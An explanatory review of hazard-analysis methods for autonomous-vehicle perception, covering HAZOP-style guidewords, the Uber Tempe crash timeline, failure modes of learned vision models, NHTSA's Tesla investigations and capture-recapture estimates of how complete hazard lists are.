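The CV-HAZOP catalogue and the corruption benchmarks both start with something that degrades an image, such as fog or a dirty lens. Analysts can also start with the system's output. Molloy and McDermid take a reported quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, and ask in what ways it could be wrong. This can reveal errors whatever their cause, including those that learned models make on clear images.

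### From vehicle hazards to the world model

Molloy and McDermid divide an autonomous system into four functions: sense, understand, decide and act. They treat the first two together as perception and analyse the point where the world model passes to the decide function. They assume that safety engineers have already studied the whole vehicle and know its hazards, such as leaving the lane or hitting the car in front. They then look for the perception errors that could cause those hazards.

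They call such an error a "hazardous internal system state". It arises when the system's model of its surroundings, or of its own condition, differs significantly from reality. A vehicle's own condition matters because the planner will leave too little room to stop if the model represents failed brakes as working. The definition sets no threshold for "significantly", so analysts have to work one out for each vehicle and situation.

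SHARD, a version of HAZOP for software that dates from the 1990s, applies a shortened list of guidewords to the data that passes between parts of a program. Molloy and McDermid considered it unsuitable because it assumes simple data, such as single numbers, whereas camera images are complex, so they adapted the original HAZOP guidewords instead.

### Ten guidewords for perception

The York list has ten guidewords, compared with CV-HAZOP's 17. The examples come partly from real systems.

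| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The system misses a relevant element | A pedestrian half hidden by a tree goes undetected |
| More | It reports more elements than are relevant | An aircraft taxiing system marks joints in the concrete as painted lines |
| Less | It reports fewer elements than are relevant | Some of the lane markings are missing |
| As well as | It reports something that is not there | A Tesla displays a cloud as a crossing truck |
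| Part of | It misses an element that is there | Only part of the road counts as drivable |
| Other than | It assigns the wrong class | A Tesla takes the moon for an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | A value has the wrong sign | An approaching pedestrian seems to be walking away |
| Early | It identifies an object sooner than necessary | The car reacts to something that needs no response yet |
| Late | It identifies an object too late for safe behaviour | The car no longer has room to stop |
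| Intermittent | An element comes and goes, or its class keeps changing | Lane markings vanish and reappear |

The definitions of "no" and "part of" are almost the same. "Part of" is more useful in the worked tables, where it means that the system recognises only some of the road. Molloy and McDermid accept that five of the guidewords overlap and might eventually merge into "false positive" and "false negative". But they think "more" and "less" will still be useful when a system miscounts objects of the same kind, for instance by reporting three cyclists as two.

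They dropped "before" and "after" because the deciding function uses the contents of the world model, not the order in which the system identified them. They concede that echoes taking different routes can reach an active sensor, such as radar, in the wrong order. They added "intermittent" after studying real malfunctions. It could count as a special case of "no", but a separate guideword makes analysts consider an object that disappears and returns.

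Many deviations are harmless. The phantom truck disappears as the Tesla drives on, but the phantom traffic light could make the car slow down unexpectedly and be hit from behind. To tell which deviations are dangerous, analysts need to know the traffic situation and how the rest of the vehicle will respond.

### Working through one row

The analysis starts with a scenario. Molloy and McDermid took the template from HAZOP-UML, a method for robots that work with people, which Jérémie Guiochet described in 2016. The template covers the type of road, the system's goal, restrictions such as weather, the starting conditions, and what counts as success or failure. It also lists the participants, the event that starts the scenario and the sequence of steps. For lane centring, the goal is to keep the car in the middle of its lane, and failure means leaving the lane or the road.

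The analysts then choose a parameter, apply a guideword and fill in the remaining columns. This row, slightly shortened, concerns a camera that estimates the bend ahead.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Automatic lane centring |
| Parameter | Predicted curvature of the lane |
| Guideword | Less |
| Deviation | The system reports a gentler bend than the real one |
| Hazard | The car does not slow down enough |
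| Situation | A main road with oncoming traffic |
| Consequence | The car crosses into the oncoming lanes or leaves the road |
| Causes | Faulty camera, misinterpreted image, value out of range, conflict with internal data |
| Safety requirement | Omitted from the published table |

A short calculation can supply the missing requirement. The sideways acceleration in a bend is the speed squared divided by the radius, and Molloy and McDermid cite a limit of 3 metres per second squared for automated steering in normal operation. Suppose a bend has a radius of 150 metres, but the camera reports 200 metres. The planner will then allow up to 24.5 metres per second (88 km/h), because 24.5² ÷ 200 = 3. On the real bend, where the highest acceptable speed is 76 km/h, that speed produces 4 metres per second squared, a third above the limit.

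If the planner aimed for 2.5 instead of 3, the car would stay within the limit as long as the reported radius was no more than 20% too large. The developers of the perception system can test against that figure, which also defines "significantly" for this row.

Other deviations lead to different kinds of requirement. If a forward-facing radar reports a negative distance to the car ahead, the software should reject the value as impossible. This requirement is worth writing down even if it seems obvious. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond properly to impossible values. For lidar, they suggest monitoring the noise in the returning light, which can reveal rain or fog, so that the vehicle can slow down or rely more on other sensors. A requirement can also concern the learned model itself, for example its training images.

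### What the published tables contain

Molloy and McDermid worked through four functions of an automated lane-keeping system. The counts below come from their tables.

| Function | Sensor | Parameters | Deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centring | Camera | 6 | 26 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Radar | 4 | 20 |
| Emergency braking | Radar | 5 | 24 |
| Forward collision warning | Radar | 5 | 24 |
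| Total | | 20 | 94 |

The three radar functions share four parameters: the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and the car's own speed and acceleration. Each parameter has the same five guidewords, so 60 of the 94 deviations are 20 deviations analysed three times. Repeating them is reasonable, because a wrong distance affects cruise control and emergency braking differently, but the 94 deviations therefore cover only 54 distinct combinations of parameter and guideword.

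Some of the entries contradict one another. A radar that overstates the distance to the car ahead makes the vehicle brake too late. If a car needs 35 metres to stop and starts braking when the reported distance falls to 35 metres, an overstatement of 10 metres leaves it only 25. One row of the emergency braking table lists the effect as braking too early, while a later row correctly lists an overstated distance as a cause of late braking. The collision warning tables contain the same contradiction. A second team would probably have noticed it, and a manufacturer that relied on the wrong row would write a requirement against the less dangerous error.

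The tables also omit some of the errors that the guidewords describe best. They apply "early" and "late" only to the brake command and the collision warning, not to object detection. No parameter covers an object's class, so there is no row for a misclassified pedestrian. There is also no row for a phantom obstacle, although Molloy and McDermid use braking for a non-existent obstacle as an example of why perception matters.

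The causes are mostly general, partly because the example deliberately does not specify the exact sensor or algorithm. For radar, they are a faulty unit, misinterpreted data and an out-of-range value, sometimes with weather or conflicting data added. But Molloy and McDermid advise users to apply the method after choosing the sensors and the type of learned model, when the analysis can reflect the actual design.

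### The Tempe crash

Molloy and McDermid illustrate "late" and "intermittent" with the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing, when an Uber test vehicle hit her. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The table shows how it classified her after that.

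| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
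| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The NTSB timeline shows that the system never identified her as a pedestrian, although Molloy and McDermid write that it did so 1.2 seconds before the impact. At that point it classified her as a bicycle and, for the first time, placed her fully in the car's path. The example still fits "late" because the system recognized the collision course too late, though it had detected an object more than four seconds earlier.

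The repeated changes of class were harmful because the software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's class changed. The software treated an object of class "other" as stationary and tended to predict that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Herzberg was walking across the lanes, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

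We can calculate what "late" meant for this car from the NTSB figures. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second (45 mph). Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking 2.1 seconds before reaching her. When the system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. A correct prediction at 2.6 seconds, when the system first classed her as a bicycle, would have left just enough room.

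An analyst who applied "intermittent" to an object's class could have asked what the planner does when the class changes, but would have needed to know Uber's software to find the answer. Without that knowledge, the analyst might have written "erratic driving", the consequence that Molloy and McDermid give for most of their intermittent deviations in lane centring and cruise control. The crash also can't be used to test the method, because Molloy and McDermid chose their guidewords after studying reported failures of this kind. A fair test would need analysts who did not already know what had gone wrong.

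Failures outside perception also contributed to the crash. After recognising the emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, then planned only a gradual slowdown. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, spent five of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

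Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

Analysing the whole control system suits these wider problems better. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* describes one such method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), using adaptive cruise control as an example. Analysts diagram the controllers, sensors, actuators and the driver's interactions with them, then look for four types of hazardous control action. In the usual form of STPA, these are failing to act, acting when it causes harm, acting at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping too soon or continuing too long. Molloy and McDermid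 see value in STPA for whole vehicles but prefer guidewords for perception, which they regard as a flow of information.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own assessment of a case it already knew, but the change addresses the fault that made the reclassifications so damaging.

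### Errors over several images

"Late" and "intermittent" describe sequences of images, but most vision benchmarks score each image separately. Suppose two detectors each process ten images a second and miss a pedestrian in 20 of 200 images, so they have the same score per image. The first misses the pedestrian in every tenth image, and a simple tracker can fill the gaps. Only the second is likely to cause a crash, because it misses the pedestrian in 20 images in a row. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres in that time, almost the full distance that the Uber vehicle needed to stop.

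*The missing link* (2021) formalises this idea as a "hazardous misperception pattern", which combines a driving situation in which a certain behaviour leads to a crash with a sequence of perception errors that can produce that behaviour. In the paper's example, a car starts to turn across the road when an oncoming vehicle is too close. A guideword such as "late" can suggest that the system might detect the oncoming vehicle too slowly, and the formal pattern then gives engineers a condition to look for in recorded or simulated drives. Engineers need both, since the definition of a pattern does not suggest which errors to consider.

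### What followed the York paper

The 2022 paper demonstrates the method but does not test it. Molloy and McDermid did not ask independent analysts to use it, compare the results of two teams, or count the hazards it missed. They anticipate the objection that competent designers would find these problems anyway, and reply that deployed vehicles still malfunction in these ways. Those malfunctions show a need for better analysis, but not that this method would have caught them.

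They also analyse each sensor separately and leave failures with a common cause for later work. This is a serious gap for vehicles that combine several sensors, because a separate table for each sensor would not reveal a cause they share. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar fail, both miss about one obstacle in 91,000, or 11 times as many.

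Molloy and McDermid propose two extensions. One is a column for the vehicle's operating mode, since an error in the relative speed of the car ahead has different effects when the vehicle is pulling away from a standstill than when it is holding a steady speed. The other is a shared list of hazards for common driving functions. Aircraft makers already keep such lists and extend them for new designs. The Airbus A380, for example, has steerable landing gear, which adds the hazard of landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way. A shared list would save manufacturers from repeating the same analysis, but any error in it would spread to every company that used it.

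The paper announced a first trial on a small delivery robot for use inside a university building. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Foundational research pillars*, an undated page from the York group, still describes robots in the group's own building as a future case study. It is unclear whether the trial took place or what the results were.

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) made the method, which they call SAUS (safety assurance of understanding in autonomous systems), part of a larger framework. SAUS turns safety requirements for the whole system into requirements for perception, which developers can then apply to the learned components. A companion method covers the decisions a system makes even when its world model is correct, so it would cover Uber's one-second delay in braking. The article reports uses of the framework's process for learned components,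 including wildfire detection from satellites and emergency braking for pedestrians, but gives no trial results for SAUS.

The York group's practical guidance is also uneven. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues published a new version of the whole-system process in July 2026, in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. But the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's undated page on the step that the guidewords should support, *3.1.2 Identifying understanding deviations*, contains only "To be determined". A company using the York method would therefore have to rely mainly on the 2022 paper, including its contradictory rows.

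### Hierarchical HAZOP

The York tables list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a single cause. An engineer who wants to prevent the error needs to know whether it comes from the training images, the training process or the model itself. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi and colleagues (2022) extend the guideword analysis to these possible sources with a method called HILLS. They illustrate it with an autonomous underwater vehicle.

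HILLS has three levels:

- the system level, which covers the hardware, software and learned components, as well as the user
- the machine-learning lifecycle, meaning the steps by which developers create and use a model
- the inside of the learned model

At the system level, the analysis works much like ordinary HAZOP. Qi and colleagues divide the vehicle into nodes, the HAZOP term for the parts under study, such as hardware components and data transmission. In one example, the hazard occurs because no data arrives from a sensor. Their remedy is a second means of perception, an acoustic guidance system that uses a different sensor.

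A second sensor helps when the first stops working, but it may not help when a learned model misreads good data. Qi and colleagues therefore added the two lower levels to cover what does not fit naturally at the system level. If the vehicle misses a docking station in murky water, for instance, analysts can ask at the lifecycle level whether the training images included murky water. The York method would record the missed station and its consequences but would probably go no further than "incorrect interpretation".

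The extra detail takes more work because each level adds nodes, and each node needs its own guidewords and interpretations. The underwater example shows how to carry out the analysis, but a small company would also need to know how many more hazards the lower levels reveal and how much time they take. Comparing HILLS with ordinary HAZOP on the same vehicle, using separate teams, could answer both questions.

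### Finding triggering conditions

A York row only partly describes a triggering condition in the sense of ISO 21448. It gives the driving situation, the error and the behaviour, but is often vague about the circumstance that causes the error. For example, one cause listed for the system failing to recognise lane markings is "Environmental Factors obscure markings".

The CV-HAZOP catalogue can make such an entry specific. From its entries on faded colours, a dense medium and a light source in front of the camera, an engineer can derive worn paint, fog and low sun, then combine each with the York scenario and test whether the car leaves its lane. The York row shows why the error is dangerous, and the catalogue helps the engineer choose which images to collect. Combining the two only identifies potential triggering conditions, and it would miss any that appear in neither list.

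ISO 26262 assigns the rating QM ("quality management") to components for which it considers ordinary quality control sufficient. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to argue that perception errors in QM components can still lead to dangerous behaviour. A manufacturer that applies guidewords only to components with a higher rating could therefore miss some dangerous perception errors.

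Farm robots need a similar analysis. *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) presents a verification process for an autonomous agricultural robot that works near people. Such a robot has no lane markings to follow, and a person may be crouching among the plants. The York guidewords could still apply to parameters such as a person's position or distance, but analysts would have to write new scenarios and set new limits for what counts as a late detection.

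## Optical causes and failures of the learned model

The York method describes how a perception system can be wrong, and the CV-HAZOP catalogue lists conditions that can cause those errors. To repair an error, an engineer also needs to know whether it comes from the image or from the model that interprets it. A network whose training images never showed an overturned lorry needs such images rather than a cleaner lens, but more training images do not help when the camera points straight into the sun.

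### Lost, degraded and clear images

Sometimes the sensor never captures the information. A parked van hides a pedestrian, or the low sun overloads part of the sensor until every cell there reads its maximum value. No model can find the pedestrian in such an image. The vehicle needs another sensor, another viewpoint or an earlier image. If it has none of these, it should slow down.

In other images the information is weak but still present, so a better model could use it. In the fog example, the pedestrian's dark coat differs from the wall behind by 0.40 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is 102 levels in an ordinary 256-level image taken in clear air. At a distance of 50 metres and a visibility of 100 metres, 23 levels remain, which should be enough for a well-trained detector. At a visibility of 50 metres, only 5 remain, and sensor noise may hide them. If the pedestrian is also 100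 metres away, the difference rounds to zero. The same catalogue entry, HID 183, covers all of these images.

A model can also fail on a clear image. Molloy and McDermid adopt a scheme with three sources of uncertainty, two of which apply here. "Model fit" is the uncertainty inherent in the model, and "scope compliance" concerns its use in situations it wasn't intended for. The third, "data quality", covers poor input. A detector that misses crouching adults in the city it was designed for needs better training. If it misses kangaroos when the car is first driven in Australia, the manufacturer could improve the training, but it could also keep the car out of Australia.

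In his thesis, Zendel writes that the catalogue's hazards mostly refer to "reduction of sensor data quality", but some entries can apply to a sharp, well-lit image. HID 370 covers an object that is more complex than expected and therefore hard to recognise. HID 537 covers a scene in which the algorithm can't determine the number of objects and reports some that do not exist.

The word "expected" is hard to apply to a learned model, because what counts as expected depends on the model's training images. An auditor who sees only a test image can't tell whether that image is unexpected. With a hand-written algorithm, the designers can explain what they expected.

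### The "algorithm" location

CV-HAZOP assigns everything inside the software to one location, "algorithm". Entry HID 1350 combines that location's parameter "models" with the guideword "part of". Its meaning is "Models are incomplete", its consequence is "System uses incomplete model data", and its example is "Misdetections due to incomplete models".

Every vision system has gaps in its model, and the three columns of HID 1350 repeat that one fault. They don't indicate which image would reveal it, because the gap could concern crouching people, tram tracks or anything else. By contrast, a tester who reads HID 271, on fast particles, knows to photograph heavy rain.

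The algorithm location is also fairly small. The last known entry for the electronics, on swapped colours, is HID 1261. If the entries are numbered in the order of the model, as they seem to be, at most about 210 of the 1,470 rows (14%) concern the algorithm.

The six stereo algorithms in the 2015 masking experiment had no training data. They relied on assumptions that a programmer could find in the code, for instance that neighbouring pixels usually lie at similar distances. An analyst can test that assumption with a scene that violates it, such as a wire fence in front of a distant wall. A neural network's assumptions are encoded in millions of learned numbers, so nobody can list them by reading the code. The experiment therefore supports the optical entries but provides little evidence about failures that come from training.

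### Failures that come from learning

Research on image recognition has found several such failures. Most of the networks in the following examples are old by 2026 standards, so the figures illustrate how these failures happen but do not indicate the error rates of current cars.

A network learns from the examples it is trained on, and few photographs show a bus on its side. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn, Li and colleagues rendered 3D models of familiar objects in random poses and ran the images through Inception-v3, a classifier from 2015. It misclassified 97% of the poses, although it recognised the same objects in their usual position. Many of those poses never occur on a road, but some do, such as an overturned lorry. ResNet-50, which was trained on the same photographs, also misclassified 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, so a second network with the same training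 data would be a poor safeguard.

An analyst could arrive at the overturned lorry by applying "reverse" to an object's orientation, one of the catalogue's parameters. The analyst can thus use the catalogue to come up with the test image, but not to judge whether the network is likely to fail on it.

Networks also learn from the background. If most boats in the training images float on water, water becomes evidence for a boat. Kai Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. With the most harmful backgrounds, models misclassified up to about 88% of the images even though they recognised the object on its own. More accurate models tended to depend less on the background. The equivalent on a road is an object against an unusual background, such as a boat on a trailer or a pedestrian on a motorway.

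Overconfidence on unfamiliar input has a simple mathematical cause. A typical classifier calculates a score for each class it knows and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in a class = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

Suppose a sofa lies on the road, and the network scores it 4 for pedestrian, 1 for pole and 0 for car. The confidence in "pedestrian" is e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or 94%. The network has no class for sofas, so this means only that "pedestrian" fits much better than the other two classes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% when given random noise.

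The same lack of an alternative can produce phantom objects, because a few matching features may be enough for the model to assign a familiar class. UNIV_CNP's poor score on the negative images of WildDash 2 is an example.

Measuring how often phantoms affect real cars is harder. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, investigated unexpected braking by Teslas for four years. It closed the case in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That decision concerns how dangerous the braking was, not what caused it. A wrong speed limit in a car's map may also make it brake unexpectedly.

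Adversarial patterns are markings designed to mislead a network. A program adjusts the pattern step by step so that many small effects on the network's calculations add up to the wrong class. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. In 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car, their classifier assigned the sign to the incorrect class they were aiming for, though a person would still have recognised it. Applying the guideword "other than" to an object's texture could lead an analyst to consider stickers in general, but it can't show which of the countless possible arrangements will work.

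### Corner cases and safety concerns

Researchers have made other lists for learned models. *Systematization of Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2020), by Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, sorts unusual inputs into five levels, roughly in order of how hard they are to detect. The last column of the table gives the closest match in CV-HAZOP.

| Level | Example | Closest match in CV-HAZOP |
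|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Overexposure, dead pixels, dirt on the windscreen | Light sources, optomechanics, electronics |
| Domain | Ordinary traffic in an unfamiliar country or in snow | Medium and object for snow, none for the country |
| Object | An animal that the training images did not include | Object |
| Scene | A tree lying on the road, an unusually large crowd | Objects |
| Scenario | A person suddenly steps into the road | Guidewords for time |

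The two lists overlap more than their origins suggest. The main difference is that a corner case is unusual relative to a model's training data, so the same image can be a corner case for one network and routine for another. Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues later added a "method layer" in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021) for cases that arise from uncertainty in the learning method or the data distribution. This is close to what HID 1350 is meant to describe.

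On its own, however, a taxonomy is a poor source of test images. "Unknown object" is a useful heading, but a tester still has to think of the object, and the taxonomy's five levels provide far fewer prompts than 884 combinations.

KI Absicherung, a German research project on the safety of learned pedestrian detection, addressed "safety concerns", which are weaknesses of deep learning that could undermine the case for a system's safety. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning in Safety-Critical Perception Tasks* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists such concerns, including training data that represent the real world poorly, changes in the world after training, unreliable confidence scores, poor labels, and performance measures that ignore safety.

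Most of these concerns do not correspond to a particular image either, but each gives a developer something to check. For example, a second team can relabel a sample to assess the labels. A safety concern is therefore more useful than HID 1350, even though both are general statements about the model.

### Separating the causes by experiment

A tester can separate optical causes from learned ones by changing one at a time. Suppose a detector sometimes misses people beside broken-down cars. The tester sets up 1,000 scenes and photographs each one four times, once for each combination of an adult standing or crouching and clean or dirty glass. In this invented example, the detector misses the following shares of the adults.

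| | Clean glass | Dirty glass |
|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 2% | 12% |
| Crouching adult | 20% | 50% |

The optics vary along each row, and the scene varies down each column. Dirt alone adds 10 percentage points to the miss rate, and crouching alone adds 18. If the two effects were additive, the detector would miss 30% of crouching adults behind dirty glass. It misses 50%, so the combination adds another 20 points. A test set with one image of dirt and one of a crouching adult would not reveal this extra effect.

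However, the conclusion depends on whether the effect of dirt is measured as a ratio or a difference. Dirt multiplies misses by 6 for standing adults but by only 2.5 for crouching ones. The number of additional misses matters more for safety, and dirt causes 300 per 1,000 crouching adults compared with 100 per 1,000 standing ones.

The tester also has to control for other differences between the images. A crouching adult covers fewer pixels than a standing one, for example, so the camera should be closer for those images. Otherwise, an effect of size will look like an effect of pose.

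The table does not show whether the dirt destroyed the information or only weakened it. To find out, the tester can test a changed model on the same images. Suppose the developers train the detector on more crouching adults, all photographed through clean glass, and its miss rate for new crouching adults falls to 4% through clean glass and 16% through dirty glass. Dirt now adds 12 points instead of 30, so much of the information must have been in the dirty images. People can then inspect the remaining misses, and a better model could find any adult that they can find.

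Zendel's team also used WildDash 2 to compare hazard effects before and after further training. But its dashcam frames came from different scenes, so the team could not hold the objects fixed while varying the optics.

### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

In real crashes, optical causes can rarely be separated so cleanly from failures of the learned model. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes in poor visibility that involved Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software. FSD relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. The new stage covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from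 about 2.4 million (NHTSA, 2026).

The conditions under investigation include sun glare, fog and airborne dust, all of which an engineer could have found in the CV-HAZOP catalogue. But the alleged defect is that the software fails to detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and to warn the driver in time, which in CV-HAZOP's terms means failing a negative test case.

The software has to recognise the fog itself, because a system that waits until it has trouble seeing an obstacle will warn the driver too late. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle, and its driver needs 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car travels 75 metres during the reaction and 64 during the braking, so the warning has to come at least 139 metres before the vehicle. At that distance, in fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the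 vehicle has less than 2% of its contrast.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. In the additional crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. It is unclear from the published summary whether that vehicle was visible in the camera images, so these failures could be due to optical conditions, the learned model or both.

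Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also says that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare, but NHTSA did not know in March which cars had it. There may have been more than nine crashes, because Tesla's data and labels did not allow a uniform search for them.

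In July, NHTSA requested figures that could help separate the causes, including the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). A large drop in fog would point to the optics or to a model that handles poor images badly. NHTSA also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the training, validation and test data for two versions of the visibility check. Few examples would suggest a gap in the training. The agency also requested the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which could help show whether a second kind of sensor would have supplied information that the cameras could not.

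A developer can reduce phantom braking by requiring more evidence before the car reacts, but the car may then miss real objects that appear faint in fog. NHTSA also asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false alarms in poor visibility, and to say whether each one increased the number of missed objects.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the question about false alarms to 23 September. When it granted the extension on 6 August, the engineering analysis was still open, and the agency had not determined that the cars have a defect. Even such a finding would not show how common optical failures are compared with failures of the learned model, because NHTSA selected these crashes for their poor visibility.

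### A different method or more parameters

Some features of learned models suggest that they need a different kind of analysis. A guideword describes a deviation from an intention, but developers do not explicitly specify what a network should compute. Molloy and McDermid call this a challenge for classical safety engineering, though they responded by adapting HAZOP rather than abandoning it. The network's internal numbers also make poor HAZOP parameters, because an analyst cannot interpret "more" of one of them.

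The opposing view is that analysts only need to add the right parameters. HILLS, the three-level method for learned systems, already extends the analysis to the steps developers take to create a model. The catalogue could be extended in the same way by making "training data" a separate location. The invented entries below show what that location might contain.

| Parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Test image |
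|---|---|---|---|
| Poses | No | No image shows an overturned vehicle | A lorry on its side |
| Surroundings | As well as | Every image of a boat also shows water | A boat on a trailer |
| Places | Part of | All images come from one country | Streets in other countries |
| Labels | Other than | Pickups have the label "car" | Pickups of several makes |
| Dates | Before | The images are older than electric scooters | A person riding a scooter |

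These entries are much better than HID 1350 because each leads to a test image and a check of the training set. They are also realistic, since Zendel's team found the mislabelled pickups in Mapillary Vistas.

Adding parameters therefore seems sufficient for gaps that people can describe, but it would not be enough for adversarial patterns or for weaknesses that depend on combinations of features that people have no names for. Overconfidence is easy to describe, but finding out how severe it is in a particular network requires measurements on unfamiliar images.

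Automatic search has an advantage for such failures because nobody has to imagine them beforehand. Alcorn and colleagues did not need to guess which poses would defeat the classifier. But their program could vary only the objects and settings they had given it, and guidewords are a sensible way to decide what such a search should vary.

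## How complete the hazard lists are

A hazard list is complete if it includes all the relevant hazards in the world, whereas hazard coverage is how much of the list a dataset represents. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) makes a similar distinction for collections of driving scenarios, which can score high on coverage even if they leave out relevant aspects of the recorded drives.

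Taylor wrote in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that an analyst should know which types of hazard he has found and which remain uninvestigated. Knowing what remains is harder, because no complete list of visual hazards exists to check against.

### The case for CV-HAZOP

Zendel and colleagues had four reasons to be confident in their list: their model follows information from the light source to the algorithm's output, they went through all 884 combinations, at least three authors covered each location, and the team compared and merged the findings. They promise "an exhaustive checklist" of visual hazards in the introduction to their 2015 paper, but write in the conclusion that the checklist "is not considered final".

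The procedure is exhaustive in that analysts visit every combination, but they can still miss a hazard because the model lacks the relevant parameter, because they overlook one of a combination's meanings, or because they see the deviation but not the harm it could do. For example, if one analyst had not read "after" as "after a certain age", the team might have visited that combination without listing faded colours.

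Neither the 2015 paper nor the 2017 audit compares the catalogue with a list that other people compiled independently, so neither gives the catalogue's recall, the share of hazards on such a list that the catalogue also contains. It is unclear whether anyone has measured recall since. Methods for measuring it are old, and safety engineers have tried several of them on HAZOP in other industries.

### Comparing two teams' lists

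Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging and releasing the animals they catch, then checking how many animals in a later catch have tags. This is called capture-recapture, and it also works with two lists of hazards:

estimated total = hazards on list A × hazards on list B ÷ hazards on both lists

Suppose team A lists 60 hazards, team B lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists. Team B found half of team A's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, its 50 are half of the total, which is therefore 100. Together the teams found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80, so about 20 are missing from both lists.

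The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold for two HAZOP teams. They use the same guidewords and have probably read the same papers, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. If another 100 hazards lie outside the experience of both teams, their lists don't change, so the estimate is still 100 although the true total is 200.

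The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an experiment that extracted citations by label and by name. An author needs only one of these to cite a result, so the two lists overlapped little, which raised the estimate. Two hazard teams would have the same problem if one consisted of lens designers and the other of programmers, and each kept to its own subject.

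Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried capture-recapture on a real project. Two companies competing for a UK Ministry of Defence contract analysed the same requirements for equipment on a land vehicle. Both used HAZOP, along with checklists and experience from similar projects. One safety auditor matched their hazard lists halfway through this phase of the project, and another, who did not know the first auditor's result, matched them at the end.

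| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by company 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by company 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Listed by both | 22 | 35 |
| Listed by at least one | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The halfway figures leave out some optional features that the project later abandoned. With those included, the estimate was about 84. By the final figures, each company had found 85% to 88% of the estimated total, with almost the same amount of work. Even so, one company missed excessive vibration and the other missed inadequate ventilation, both simple hazards.

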